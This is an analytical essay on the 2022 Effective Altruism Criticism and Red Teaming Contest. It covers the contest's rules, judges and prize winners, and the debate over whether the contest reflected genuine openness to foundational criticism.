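# The 2022 EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest and whether it showed real openness

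## What the contest was and how it was run

The EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest was a 2022 writing competition that paid people to criticise effective altruism. Three people who worked in the movement organised it. It drew 341 entries, and 31 of them shared $120,000. Some observers saw it as a sign of unusual openness, while others thought it mostly rewarded criticism that didn't challenge the movement's assumptions.

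Effective altruism (EA) is an attempt to find the best ways of doing good and put them into practice. Scholars at Oxford first formalised the idea. Tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply it, according to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website. They tend to work on global health, animal welfare, or catastrophic risks such as those from artificial intelligence. *Frequent questions & honest objections*, on the same website, explains that the movement has no central authority. However, a nonprofit, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), runs conferences, supports local groups and maintains the EA Forum, the discussion site where most of the contest took place.

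### The organisers and their reasons

*Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* (Lizka, Joshua and Fin, 2022) introduced the contest on the Forum on 25 March 2022. It was written by Lizka Vaintrob, the content specialist at CEA; Joshua Teperowski Monrad, a biosecurity programme associate at Effective Giving, which advises donors; and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. They were still working out the details but wanted to commit to supporting critical work. They suggested a prize pool of up to about $100,000 and four draft criteria (critical, important, novel, constructive), and asked Forum users what they had missed.

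Two of the replies match changes in the final rules. One reader pointed out that requiring a piece to be "critical" would give an author who started out unsure a reason to reach a negative conclusion. The organisers answered that they meant a critical frame of mind at the start, whatever the verdict. Another reader worried that people would strain to look original and neglect the duller work of rechecking old claims. The full call, published on 1 June, allowed an entry to conclude that its target was broadly right and made novelty welcome but optional.

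The main reason *Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) gave for the contest was that there is less good criticism than its value warrants. Checking other people's sources is slow and earns little recognition. Charities also lack the feedback that businesses get from profits, because a charity can keep raising money without achieving much, so someone has to create that feedback deliberately. The organisers thought this mattered most for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because so many of its ideas are new and untested.

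The organisers also worried that as EA grew, the willingness to question and be questioned on which it had prided itself might give way to "a culture of over-deference". They quoted William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, who had told an EA conference that year that social movements can turn into clubs where people must hold certain beliefs to get funding. Monrad had argued in January that a movement can fail by growing in the wrong direction as well as by failing to grow, and that it is easier to change direction while the movement is small.

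The organizers' smaller goals were to bring in outside experts, raise the average quality of criticism, and help people who privately doubted a claim discover that others doubted it too. They wrote that the contest was not about "making EA look open-minded or self-scrutinizing in a performative way". They wanted to reward work they found useful, even if it was unlikely to be popular.

### What they offered and what they asked for

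The organisers planned to award $100,000 in prizes: $20,000 for each winner, $5,000 for each runner-up and $1,000 for each honourable mention. They said they might award another $100,000 for outstanding work that looked likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment in effective altruism". Anyone who referred somebody else's prize-winning piece could collect 5% of its prize, from $50 for an honourable mention to $1,000 for a winner, provided that the author had not entered it and nobody else had referred it first. People who could not afford to work on a large project unpaid could ask for help with funding in advance.

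The prize money came from the regranting programme of the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The exchange went bankrupt about six weeks after the contest results were announced (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022, *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles*). CEA gave operational support, such as coordinating the judges.

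Entrants did not need any connection with EA. They could post on the Forum with the contest's tag or send their work through a form, and they could do either anonymously. Work from before 25 March did not qualify. The organisers also invited authors to name one to three people who most needed to pay attention to the critique, and promised to pass it on where they could.

Judges would ask of each entry, "to what extent did this cause me to change my mind about something important?" Becoming more or less confident counted as a change of mind. The organisers then listed seven virtues, and did not expect every winner to have all of them:

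- Critical: the author questions some part of EA's theory or practice, whatever the conclusion.
- Important: the issue matters for how much good the movement can do.
- Constructive and action-relevant: where possible, the author recommends a specific, realistic change in action or belief.
- Transparent and legible: the author is open about expertise, confidence and method, so that other people can argue with the piece.
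- Aware: the author has looked for existing replies to the argument and deals with them.
- Novel: the argument is new, or the author puts a familiar one in a new way.
- Focused: the author takes on a small number of arguments and aims them at specific texts, decisions or claims.

The organisers discouraged personal attacks and "punching down", and cautioned against questioning an individual's motives. They also said that they would not favour arguments for caution over arguments for urgency, and that they were just as interested to hear that EA was not being weird enough.

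The organisers were relaxed about the form of an entry but suggested seven kinds. *Resource for criticisms and red teaming* (Lizka and finm, 2022), published the same day, explained most of them more fully. Red teaming, a technique used by defence and intelligence agencies, means looking for the strongest reasonable case against a plan or claim, whatever one believes about it. In a minimal-trust investigation, the author starts from real doubt and works through the case for and against a claim from the bottom up, without relying on other people's judgement. Less ambitious authors could trace a much-repeated claim back to its source, as an earlier Forum writer had done with comparisons between the cost-effectiveness of guide dogs and trachoma surgery. They could also write up a disagreement jointly with an opponent, or set out something that confused them. The organisers also suggested evaluating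 an organisation's record, or taking an existing criticism from outside EA and putting its strongest version in terms that people inside would follow.

### The panel

Ten people made up the panel when the contest opened. The organisers listed them with these positions:

| Panelist | Position in June 2022 |
|---|---|
| Rebecca Kagan | Law student at Harvard; formerly at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
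| Jessica McCurdy | Groups associate, CEA |
| Zachary Robinson | Chief of staff, Open Philanthropy (the largest EA-aligned funder) |
| Applied Divinity Studies | Independent blogger |
| Charlotte Siegmann | Research fellow, Longview Philanthropy; predoctoral fellow in economics, Global Priorities Institute |
| TJ | Research scholar, Future of Humanity Institute |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Independent researcher; CEA board member |
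| Gavin Leech | Founder of Arb Research; AI PhD student; adviser to the Emergent Ventures panel on AI talent |
| Nicole Ross | Head of community health, CEA |
| Xuan (Tan Zhi Xuan) | AI PhD student at MIT; board member of EA Singapore |

Ross later stepped down because of other commitments. The organisers had by then received more entries than they expected, and they invited Aaron Gertler and Bruce Tsai to join, which brought the panel to eleven judges. While the contest was still running, people objected to the choice of panelists and the wording of the call. One of these objections, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022), was itself an entry.

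At least two panelists had to read every submission, and nobody could veto a winner. The organisers later explained that allowing vetoes, or requiring a piece to satisfy everyone, would have favoured uncontroversial work. A prize therefore did not mean that the whole panel endorsed the piece, and some disagreements about what to reward remained unresolved when the prizes were awarded. The panelists tried to find experts for technical subjects outside their own competence.

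Panelists were supposed to recuse themselves if they had a conflict of interest, and in several cases they did so for entries about organisations they knew from the inside. Mowshowitz's entry criticised the contest itself, so every judge had a conflict of interest and the rule could not work, though at least one judge still recused themselves.

### Entries, votes and prizes

The call set the deadline at 11:59 pm British time on 1 September 2022. An organiser who hadn't noticed this told a commenter that the deadline was midnight "Anywhere on Earth", then kept to the later time, which gave entrants thirteen extra hours. EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* (2022), the tag page that collects the posts, lists dozens of pieces from the last three days, including one posted three minutes before the extended deadline.

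The organisers had promised results by the end of September but warned that the number of entries might delay them by a week or two. They posted the winners at 01:50 UTC on 1 October, less than two hours late in that time zone.

Of the 341 submissions, 105 came through the form and the other 236 were tagged Forum posts. The organisers disqualified about 45, usually because they predated the March cut-off. Of the roughly 296 eligible entries, about 60 became finalists and 31 won prizes, or about a tenth of eligible entries and half of the finalists.

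The panel cast nearly 800 votes, or about 2.3 per entry. Every entry received at least two votes, which accounts for 682 of the total. Fewer than 120 votes remained for third and later opinions, so at least 220 entries, about two-thirds of the field, must have had exactly two. Entries in the top two tiers received four or more. Some honourable mentions had only two, so two readers could decide a $1,000 prize. This is not scandalous for a contest with eleven part-time judges, but it means that only two people voted on most of the losing entries.

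The work was also divided unevenly. Leech and Tsai together gave more than a quarter of all the scores. One panelist reported in *What I learned from the criticism contest* (2022) that they had read 170 entries, half of those submitted. The same panelist noticed that asking for criticism had led people to present mere disagreements and small improvements as "capital-c Criticisms", in a more hostile tone than the content called for.

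The money went out as follows.

| Tier | Offer per prize | Prizes given | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | $20,000 | 3 | $65,000 |
| Runner-up | $5,000 | 7 | $35,000 |
| Honourable mention | $1,000 | 20 | $20,000 |
| Work likely to change EA's course | $100,000 | 0 | $0 |

The 31 winning entries received 30 prizes because one author won a joint award of $25,000 for two overlapping posts. The top three prizes made up more than half of the money. The total was a fifth more than the planned $100,000, but the results list no winner of the special $100,000 prize. The organisers had said only that they might award it.

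### What "openness" could mean

Whether the contest showed openness depends on what openness means. In one sense, a movement is open if it invites criticism, and the contest plainly did that, since anybody could enter, under any name, for cash prizes. On the movement's website, *Frequent questions & honest objections* still says that EA has "a culture of actively inviting criticism of its own ideas".

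Inviting criticism shows little openness if the host then chooses what to reward. A harder test is whether the panel gave prizes to criticism that people in EA would rather not have heard. Answering that requires looking at what the call encouraged, who the judges were, and how the winning entries differ from the losing ones. The number of entries and the size of the prize pool don't help.

Monrad had warned in April 2022 that criticism without action can be worse than no criticism, because it creates an appearance of receptiveness. In the call, Vaintrob and colleagues described positive change as the contest's ultimate goal, and said they were interested in meeting the winners to discuss how to turn their work into concrete changes. To tell whether such changes followed, one needs to know what the criticised organisations did next. A list of prizes isn't enough, because an organisation can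 carry on as before after its critic wins a prize, or change its practice because of a piece that won nothing.

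## The dispute over the wording of the call and the choice of judges

Nobody prominent in EA appears to have claimed publicly that the contest proved the movement's openness. On 3 June 2022, two days after Vaintrob and colleagues published the call, William MacAskill tweeted that he would love to see "more deep, constructive critical engagement" and invited his followers to compete for the prize. He made no claim about what the prize showed. The organisers had denied wanting to make EA look open-minded for show.

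The Forum post *Self-Criticism Serves a Crucial but Limited Role* argues that EA was right to start paying for better criticism, but that most of the people who respond are participants in EA, since they know enough about it to win.

Vaintrob tried to reach outsiders by asking a statistics blog at Columbia University to share the call. The blogger did so in *Contest for critically engaging with effective altruism* (2022), remarking that it seemed like a good idea. One reader thought that paying one's critics might be an admirable break from the habit of looking for confirmation, though he wondered whether the money could do more good elsewhere. Several readers couldn't work out what the organisers wanted, and one gave up after half an hour. Another objected that critics who must first study a group's world view are unlikely to get it out of its groupthink.

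The blogger Scott Alexander came closest to treating the contest as evidence of openness. In July 2022 he wrote that EA's problem was liking criticism too much, with the prize as his prime example. He also cited votes on the EA Forum, where a careful post by a community leader might get 25 to 50 upvotes while an attack on one style of development aid got 389. Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, had already argued the opposite.

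### Mowshowitz's close reading

Mowshowitz first criticised the call on Twitter, in an exchange he published as *Transcript of a Twitter discussion on EA from June 2022*. In July he wrote a long essay and entered it in the contest. He began by praising the contest's existence, its large prizes, and the possibility of a larger prize for an especially compelling criticism. He thought the contest was worth running as long as nobody later used it to claim that EA had dealt with its fundamental critics.

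He complained that EA welcomes criticism of its tactics, and mostly of its strategy too, but only from people who accept its framework. He summarised that framework as 21 assumptions, which he said the contest mostly took as given. He disagreed with most of them.

| Mowshowitz's own view | Assumptions on his list |
|---|---|
| Strongly disagrees (13) | Utilitarianism; suffering as the thing that is bad; handing out money through grant applications; selfless action as the best way to do good; cooperation over competition; giving no extra weight to oneself, family or neighbours; making converts; protecting EA's reputation; ignoring topics that already get attention and often trusting the consensus; personal sacrifice; moral judgement of people who fall short; veganism; giving no value to anything outside the framework |
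| Wants less of it than EA does, but more than most people do (4) | Measuring things; planning one's life around impact; a vast obligation to the future; belief in the movement and its methods |
| Agrees (4) | Caring about scale; doing what works; the extreme badness of losing all future value; accepting that nobody lives up to the whole list |

Mowshowitz hardly argued for any of these disagreements. One Forum commenter complained that this made it difficult for even a willing reader to change their mind. Mowshowitz replied that he would never have finished if he had explained them all, and that the discussion would have shifted away from the contest. That is reasonable, but it means the list is one observer's impression of EA. Another commenter had a different impression. They had met pushback for not being vegan or vegetarian, but thought that only a small fraction of people in EA pressed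 others about it.

The list also describes the movement, while Mowshowitz's claim was about the contest. To connect the two, he went through the judging criteria almost word by word.

He started with the word "critical", pointing out that the organisers spent most of their explanation of it saying that authors didn't have to disagree with anything. He got the impression that the ideal entry would look like a critical assessment but end by agreeing with its target.

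The organisers defined an "important" issue as one that matters "for our ability to do the most good as a movement". Mowshowitz said he cared about good being done and did not care at all whether EA did it. A finding that people could do much more good outside EA would be very important, but it would be awkward to describe as helping the movement.

Mowshowitz disliked the "constructive" criterion most and would probably have deleted it. He thought it would silence criticism, as bosses often do by telling staff not to bring them a problem without a solution. A red team's job is to find where a plan will fail, and fixing the plan is a separate job that may need different people. The organisers hoped for "some specific, realistic action or change of belief". A critic who thinks EA should stop what it is doing has nothing like that to offer, or at least nothing that EA would call realistic.

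Mowshowitz also objected to having criteria such as transparency and focus at all. He loved the organisers' opening question, whether a piece had changed the judge's mind, which a judge can simply answer. If the judge also awards marks for the other criteria, entrants will write to collect those marks. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops working well once people aim at it. Mowshowitz compared two teachers who set an essay on population ethics. One asks for a succinct and well-justified position and mentions that four or five pages is probably about right, while the other docks marks for the wrong margins. He thought the organisers had written their instructions like the second teacher.

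### How well the reading fits the text

Mowshowitz admitted that his reading of the call often went beyond its literal wording. He was describing the impression the wording leaves, and he didn't think the organisers had created that impression deliberately.

Some of the text contradicts that impression. Vaintrob and colleagues wrote, "You're welcome to make broad criticisms of effective altruism". They listed philosophical critiques as a possible format and normative claims as a possible target. They said it was fine just to point out that something was going wrong, and told entrants more than once that a piece need not meet every criterion. In one of those places they explained that the criteria can help authors change people's minds, which is close to the wording Mowshowitz had asked for. That sentence is missing from the passage he quoted, so the organisers may have added it later.

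The wording of "critical" also has an innocent explanation, since it addresses the earlier worry that a prize for criticism would push undecided authors towards negative conclusions. Mowshowitz saw the same danger but preferred to accept it, which meant that some people would investigate a claim, find nothing wrong and win nothing.

His weakest argument was that the organisers had made importance optional. He based this on their statement that changing one's mind could mean revising a best guess "or just" becoming more or less confident "in this important thing", although they called the thing important in that same phrase.

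He had a stronger case on "constructive" and "as a movement". The organisers said it was "even better" to suggest an improvement, which put critics without one at a disadvantage. They also said they would look for the listed features when judging, so the list was more than writing advice. Straight after welcoming broad criticisms, they steered people towards focused ones, which they thought were especially likely to be new.

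Whether any of this discouraged foundational criticism depends on how potential entrants read it. Mowshowitz said he would change his mind if he learned that he had repeatedly misjudged how people read such things. Two comments give his view a little support, though they don't tell us much about how many others stayed away. A reader called Kronopath told Alexander that they had considered entering but decided against it for the reasons Mowshowitz gave. Another person later wrote under the results that they had wanted to submit a fundamental critique but had found the task overwhelming and doubted that the judges would welcome it. They cited Mowshowitz's essay as the source of that doubt, so the essay may have put off some of the critics he wanted to hear from.

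A commenter on the *Transcript of a Twitter discussion on EA from June 2022* objected that the contest excluded older work, even though there was excellent past criticism that deserved a reward. The commenter argued that people who write to a timetable set by the judges are more likely to share EA's basic assumptions and suggest changes only to the details. Another commenter had suggested that the real test was whether Benquo, a blogger critical of EA, got the $100,000. Someone pointed out that Benquo might not have written anything recent enough to qualify.

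### A panel of insiders

Mowshowitz described the judges as EA insiders who probably accepted the movement's core principles. He had assumed insiders would judge the contest, so he didn't notice the panel's make-up until somebody on Twitter raised it. According to the positions listed in the call, seven of the ten judges worked for or sat on the board of an EA organisation or a research institute close to the movement.

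Mowshowitz himself gave a good defence of choosing judges from within EA. If the aim is to change minds in EA, people in EA have to do the judging, since only they can report whether their minds have changed. But this defence works only if the judges vote on that alone. When they also give credit for being constructive or for engaging with existing replies, they apply their own idea of a good argument, which an outsider might not share. An all-insider panel may also discourage people who plan to tell insiders something unwelcome.

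Vaintrob and colleagues had anticipated the simpler worry that judges would protect their own employers. They promised that a judge's ties to an organisation would not count against its critics, and they let entrants ask for particular judges to step aside. These measures help someone who wants to criticise CEA, but not someone who rejects a belief that all the judges hold.

The judges did not all hold the same beliefs. One of them, a self-described leftist and non-consequentialist (someone who denies that outcomes alone decide what is right), basically agreed with Mowshowitz's critique and said that the entries lacked important classes of criticism. This judge would have framed the contest differently, and quoted a suggestion from Michael Nielsen, a scientist who had written his own critique of EA, for a second panel of people strongly opposed to EA, who might well reach different conclusions.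 The organisers never tried this, though it would have been an easy way to find out how much the choice of judges mattered.

Mowshowitz also feared that a large panel would average its judgments into a consensus, even without vetoes. That was less likely than he thought, because two readers could decide whether an entry got an honourable mention. The organisers later said they hadn't wanted to exclude challenges to EA's basic framework that had strong advocates on the panel.

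### Alexander's reply

Alexander wrote his essay because he knew somebody would write one like Mowshowitz's. He argued that whenever an organisation invites criticism, someone will say it only wants the harmless kind. Since people would say this whether or not it was true, he thought they should be unusually careful about believing it. He thought the claim was backwards in this case, and that people in power find specific criticism harder to take than sweeping criticism.

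His main example came from his own field, psychiatry. At the American Psychiatric Association's 2019 meeting, he found a long list of seminars about racism, sexism and inequality in the profession. Psychiatrists there, he wrote, will enthusiastically agree that psychiatry is systemically racist and that the real problem is capitalism, and perhaps offer examples of their own. But they get defensive when asked why they prescribe esketamine for stubborn depression instead of ordinary ketamine. (Esketamine is one of the two mirror-image molecules that make up ordinary ketamine.) The question is narrow and challenges nothing fundamental, but it implies that this particular doctor may be failing patients whom another doctor would treat better, and that they should learn about a drug that could get them into trouble. The charge of racism accuses nobody in particular, so the doctor can answer it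 by being more aware.

He thought the same was true of EA. He compared a post about the movement's blind spots, such as its individualism, with a critique of Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform. He could have guessed the post's conclusion before reading it, and he couldn't think of anyone who would lose status if it was right. He couldn't have predicted the critique's conclusion, which made particular people look bad. The replies were polite, but he thought the critique had upset people.

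Alexander also argued that movements change their basic assumptions when specific failures pile up and somebody finds a better framework that explains them, much as astronomers recorded a small error in the predicted orbit of Mercury before Einstein accounted for it. He thought that people paid to propose a new framework before there were enough failures to point to one would preach instead. Readers who knew the history objected that Einstein worked mainly from thought experiments and used results like Mercury's orbit afterwards to persuade other physicists. That weakens the analogy, but a movement could still learn a lot from many well-documented mistakes.

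Mowshowitz replied in the comments, and Alexander printed the reply in a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism* (2022). Mowshowitz said that the psychiatrists at the conference were "totally faking it". He argued that their talks didn't question psychiatry at all, because you could find the same talks at any other profession's conference. He said that if somebody did question psychiatry as a whole, people would look at them strangely and find a way to ignore them. He added that he had gone through the call line by line partly because Alexander was right about the value of concrete examples.

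Mowshowitz sorted criticism by which assumptions the critic accepts, while Alexander sorted it by how specific it is and who has to answer for it. A critic can accept everything EA believes and still be vague, or reject half of it and still criticize a single grant. People can bristle at criticism of their own decisions and also ignore someone who thinks the whole project is misconceived.

Alexander's example is weaker evidence against Mowshowitz's view than it first seems. It shows that people applaud criticism that has no consequences for them, which is a kind of performance, but it doesn't show that they listen to foundational criticism when it does have consequences. The same applies to his upvotes, since upvoting commits no one to anything. His stronger point is that a contest should award prizes for specific criticism, because people can check it and act on it, whereas they may agree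 with a general criticism and do nothing.

A development researcher whose book review had prompted Alexander's essay pointed out in the follow-up that general criticism is often based on specific failures. Specialists complain about "individualism" in aid because they have read detailed accounts of failed projects, which are too long to fit into a forum post. A complaint that sounds like preaching to Alexander may therefore summarize evidence he hasn't seen.

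Kronopath compared the contest to one in which the Catholic Church asked for essays about its sins, but the small print implied that a group of cardinals would judge what counts as a sin by the teachings of Jesus. Anyone who thought those teachings were wrong would stay away. Alexander liked the analogy and replied with one about a new pastor who asks his congregation for criticism. The pastor hopes to hear that he sings off-key or that the church picnic never has enough food, but somebody tells him that there is no God. Alexander thought the pastor could fairly say he had wanted a different sort of criticism, provided he had said so beforehand and had thought responsibly about God at some point.

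Alexander's example of the pastor would be a good defence of a contest for fact-checking and project reviews. Mowshowitz did not object to such a contest, as long as its organisers described it that way. The organisers of this contest had not done so beforehand, and had explicitly welcomed broad criticism. Alexander admitted that he hadn't checked what the contest did and didn't ask for.

### "Shallow" and "deep" critiques

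The argument returned in January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed, when an anonymous group calling itself ConcernedEAs published a long post called "Doing EA Better". The group later reissued one part as *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, which argued that EA is very open to "shallow" critiques but remarkably resistant to "deep" ones. A shallow critique makes a technical adjustment in EA's own vocabulary, such as rating some intervention 12% higher. A deep critique suggests that one of EA's fundamental ways of doing things is wrong, criticises prominent people, comes from a different politics, or sounds as though an outsider wrote it.

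This definition combines the two distinctions that Mowshowitz and Alexander had used separately. Criticism of a prominent person is specific, and by Alexander's account it should sting even if the critic accepts all of EA's assumptions. The group's main example, an anonymous contest entry that won nothing, had both features. It warned that EA had a blind spot about conflicts of interest, and about money from Sam Bankman-Fried in particular.

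The group also attributed the resistance to EA's funding, which neither blogger had stressed. It argued that because a few closely connected funders pay for most work in EA, people who need that money have reason to keep deep criticism to themselves or publish it under a pseudonym. ConcernedEAs still called contests like this one "very valuable", but saw them as one tool among many, best suited to specific, shallow critiques. They wanted people with heterodox views on the judging panels and warned EA not to cite a contest as proof that it was doing something about criticism.

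Commenters asked for at least one high-quality deep critique that EA had failed to consider properly. Somebody pointed again to the Bankman-Fried entry. One of those who had asked replied that the entry would have had more effect if it had said less about conflicts of interest in general and more about the dangers of cryptocurrency, which is the same complaint about vagueness that Alexander made. Another commenter thought the entry had been perfectly concrete.

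People also disagreed about what "deep" meant. One commenter offered their own pseudonymous post about EA's culture as a deep criticism, and another replied that it didn't seem to criticize EA at all. Others suspected that "deep" mostly meant left-wing, and asked for examples from moderates or conservatives.

The most serious objection was that the group had assumed its conclusion. Effective altruists might ignore anti-capitalist critiques because they are closed-minded, or because they have considered the critiques and found them bad. Counting the ignored critiques can't show which explanation is right. Someone has to defend a particular critique on its merits, which the post mostly didn't do.

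### The prize for criticising the contest

Mowshowitz had set up a prediction market on whether his essay would win at least a second prize. The essay won an honourable mention, worth $1,000. The panel liked how he used the contest itself as a concrete example to bring out assumptions that people in EA often leave unspoken, and it thought his list of 21 assumptions was a good starting point for discussion. But it found the essay long and a bit convoluted, and many judges disagreed with what he said about criticism. One judge, in *What I learned from the criticism contest*, put the essay among the entries they disagreed with, but was "really impressed" by the list and counted only two errors in it.

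The panel also marked the essay down for lacking concrete recommendations that many people in EA could act on. Mowshowitz had ended with several recommendations, such as judging only by whether minds were changed and giving decisions to small groups or individuals, but these were mainly useful to people who hand out money. He had predicted that the judges would hold this sort of thing against a critic.

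He later called the essay "largely a failed experiment". He wrote that he had enjoyed himself and that winning a lesser prize had in a sense proved his point, but he didn't think he had changed anyone's mind. He still thought that EA wanted criticism only in narrow, friendly forms and that this mattered. If he had the choice again, he wouldn't bother writing the essay.

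## Which entries won and which did not

In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, Mowshowitz wrote that the choice of winners would be "an informative experiment". The organisers said they hadn't deliberately picked winners from different categories. They sorted most of the winners under subject headings afterwards to give the announcement some structure, and left the top prizes without a heading.

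| Tier | Organisers' heading | Entry | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | None | Alex Bates, review of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model | $25,000, joint with the next |
| Top | None | Alex Bates, methods for uncertainty analysis | Joint with the above |
| Top | None | Jennifer Lin, review of the "biological anchors" report | $20,000 |
| Top | None | Lukas Gloor, population ethics without axiology | $20,000 |
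| Second | Specific concepts and assumptions | Haydn Belfield, on AI races | $5,000 |
| Second | Specific concepts and assumptions | Toby Crisford, against "anthropic shadow" | $5,000 |
| Second | Specific organisations | eaanonymous1234, evaluation of Animal Charity Evaluators | $5,000 |
| Second | Specific organisations | AnonymousEAForumAccount, on CEA's community building | $5,000 |
| Second | Specific organisations | Nuño Sempere, on Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants | $5,000 |
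| Second | EA as a phenomenon | Tyler Alterman, "Effective altruism in the garden of ends" | $5,000 |
| Second | EA as a phenomenon | Michael Nielsen, "Notes on effective altruism" | $5,000 |
| Mention | Philosophical work | Nicolas Côté and Bastian Steuwer, on marginalism | $1,000 |
| Mention | Philosophical work | Michael Plant, on bargaining under moral uncertainty | $1,000 |
| Mention | Philosophical work | Richard Pettigrew, on longtermism and risk | $1,000 |
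| Mention | Philosophical work | David Thorstad, on existential risk pessimism | $1,000 |
| Mention | Philosophical work | Eli Lifland, on extinction risk and future people | $1,000 |
| Mention | Philosophical work | Magnus Vinding, on a chapter by MacAskill | $1,000 |
| Mention | Philosophical work | Spencer Greenberg, on moral anti-realism and EA | $1,000 |
| Mention | Climate and energy | cwa, on climate uncertainty | $1,000 |
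| Mention | Climate and energy | Corentin Biteau, on energy descent | $1,000 |
| Mention | Specific organisations | Sam Nolan, on GiveWell's analysis of GiveDirectly | $1,000 |
| Mention | Specific organisations | Michael Plant, on Open Philanthropy's priorities | $1,000 |
| Mention | Specific organisations | Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant, on deworming | $1,000 |
| Mention | Specific organisations | Nuño Sempere, a private submission | $1,000 |
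| Mention | Real-world dynamics in EA | Abraham Rowe, "Critiques of EA that I want to read" | $1,000 |
| Mention | Real-world dynamics in EA | Elizabeth Van Nostrand, on vegan nutrition | $1,000 |
| Mention | Real-world dynamics in EA | Jan Kulveit, on how money can make things worse | $1,000 |
| Mention | Real-world dynamics in EA | AnonymousThrowAway, on hiring for operations | $1,000 |
| Mention | Real-world dynamics in EA | Zvi Mowshowitz, on the contest itself | $1,000 |
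| Mention | Real-world dynamics in EA | Helen, "Leaning into EA Disillusionment" | $1,000 |
| Mention | Real-world dynamics in EA | Étienne Fortier-Dubois, on aesthetics | $1,000 |

### Five winners and what they challenged

Jennifer Lin reviewed a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which many longtermists relied on to judge when very powerful AI might arrive. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computing power of a human brain or all the computation that took place over the course of evolution to produce one. The evolutionary figure is a kind of upper limit, because if people had enough computing power to rerun evolution, they should at worst be able to find an intelligent system by searching for it.

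Lin objected that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that contains such a system and that a computer could search efficiently, so the evolutionary limit may not hold. She also doubted that the designs of 2022 would scale up to general intelligence. Some people were reassured by a theorem that simple neural networks can represent almost any function, but a network that can represent a function may still fail to learn it. When one reader complained that she had analysed only the simplest kind of network, Lin agreed that she hadn't ruled out the others and said she hadn't claimed to. AI systems have become far more capable since 2022, which weakens her doubt about scaling but doesn't affect her objection to the evolutionary limit.

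This seriously challenged an influential work, but it accepted that EA should be forecasting AI and argued about how to do it. Haydn Belfield's essay was similar in that respect. He told the stories of Leo Szilard, a physicist who pushed for an American atomic bomb because he feared Germany would build one first, and Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans when American officials badly overestimated the Soviet missile force. Belfield worried that well-meaning people in AI would likewise become convinced that they were "in an existential race with an unsafe and misuse-prone opponent". He expected this to happen within the next few decades. Competition between AI companies has intensified so much since 2022 that his warning is already topical.

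Lukas Gloor's entry is harder to classify. Population ethics deals with choices that affect who will exist, and philosophers usually approach it through an axiology, an account of which outcomes are objectively better. Gloor started from the individual instead. He argued that everyone must follow a minimal morality, roughly "don't be a jerk", and that what to do beyond that is in important ways up to each person. The contest's leftist judge took this to mean that a decent person need not care about creating happy future people, though they probably should care about justice between countries and generations. That would remove one of the supports for longtermism. But Gloor also left room for people to choose EA as a goal, and the panel liked that he did this without putting them under overwhelming moral pressure.

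Michael Nielsen's notes, which won $5,000, were the broadest of the winning critiques. He used the term "EA judo" for the reply that an outsider's valid objection strengthens EA because it helps people in EA do good more effectively. Nielsen granted that this might be true in principle, but pointed out that real EA organisations have fashions, power games and biases like any others. He thought that if people gave this reply too often, they should look for more fundamental problems. Several panelists later found themselves using the phrase, and the prize could itself be seen as an example of EA judo, since it rewarded Nielsen for helping to improve EA. He also wrote about "misery traps", in which people become very stressed by the worry that they are living wrongly.

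Tyler Alterman wrote about his own path into an all-consuming version of EA and out again. Even someone who cares only about consequences has reason to see friends or read novels, because these keep a person going. Alterman argued that doing such things *because* they are useful can spoil them, as reading a favourite book for a good mark can spoil the book. The panel praised his account and its use of John Stuart Mill's breakdown as a precedent.

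The panel's complaints about these last two entries support part of Mowshowitz's prediction. The panel thought Nielsen's post was weaker for not suggesting an alternative to EA, and it found Alterman's alternative unconvincing and many of his recommendations vague. One panelist speculated that the more an entry criticised EA's foundations, the less likely it was to offer crisp recommendations, since both take a lot of work. If so, judges who preferred actionable criticism would tend to mark down foundational criticism even if they had nothing against it. Even so, both entries won second prizes.

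### Counting the winners

Bob Jacobs ran the EA group in Ghent until 2024, when he quit in protest over a scandal involving Manifest, a forecasting conference. In an April 2025 essay, *How democratic is effective altruism really*, he wrote that the contest at first seemed like strong evidence that EA rewards critiques, but that looking at who won and who lost complicated this.

Jacobs described the reception of a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who called the study of existential risk too "techno-utopian" and in need of democratic reform. Some people reportedly tried to suppress it for fear of alienating funders. He inferred that EA encourages critique as long as it doesn't threaten the movement's financial or ideological foundations. A commenter replied that he had ignored a simpler explanation for the hostility, that the paper might not have been very good. The contest results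 are hard to interpret for the same reason, since an entry can lose because the judges dislike its message or because it is weak.

Another commenter on the essay judged from the summaries that only four winners, Alterman, Nielsen, Rowe and Helen, had criticised effective altruism. The commenter defined such criticism as what a sceptical outsider would say, or something that might make a committed member think less of EA or consider leaving. They left out Mowshowitz because he criticised the contest. The four won $12,000 in total, a tenth of the prize money.

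That count is reasonable but easy to dispute. Rowe's entry is mostly a list of critiques he would like someone else to write. Greenberg's entry, which the commenter left out, argues that the movement is hard to reconcile with the belief, held by many people in EA, that there are no objective moral truths. That argument could well make a member think again.

The count also leaves out philosophy that challenges the reasoning behind EA's priorities. Gloor belongs there if one reads him as rejecting the usual basis for longtermism. Pettigrew argued against expected utility theory, the standard method of weighing outcomes by their probability, on the ground that it leaves out aversion to risk. Thorstad built a model in which people who think extinction is likely should often put less value on preventing it, unless they expect the danger to pass soon. (The panel thought the top comment under Thorstad's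 post answered him so well that it gave the commenter $1,000 too, from the Forum's own budget.)

| What counts | Winning entries | Money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisers' heading for criticism of EA as a phenomenon | 2 | $10,000 | 8% |
| The commenter's four | 4 | $12,000 | 10% |
| Those four, Pettigrew and Thorstad | 6 | $14,000 | 12% |
| Those six and Gloor | 7 | $34,000 | 28% |
| Entries aimed at a named organisation, piece of work or project | 12 | $66,000 | 55% |

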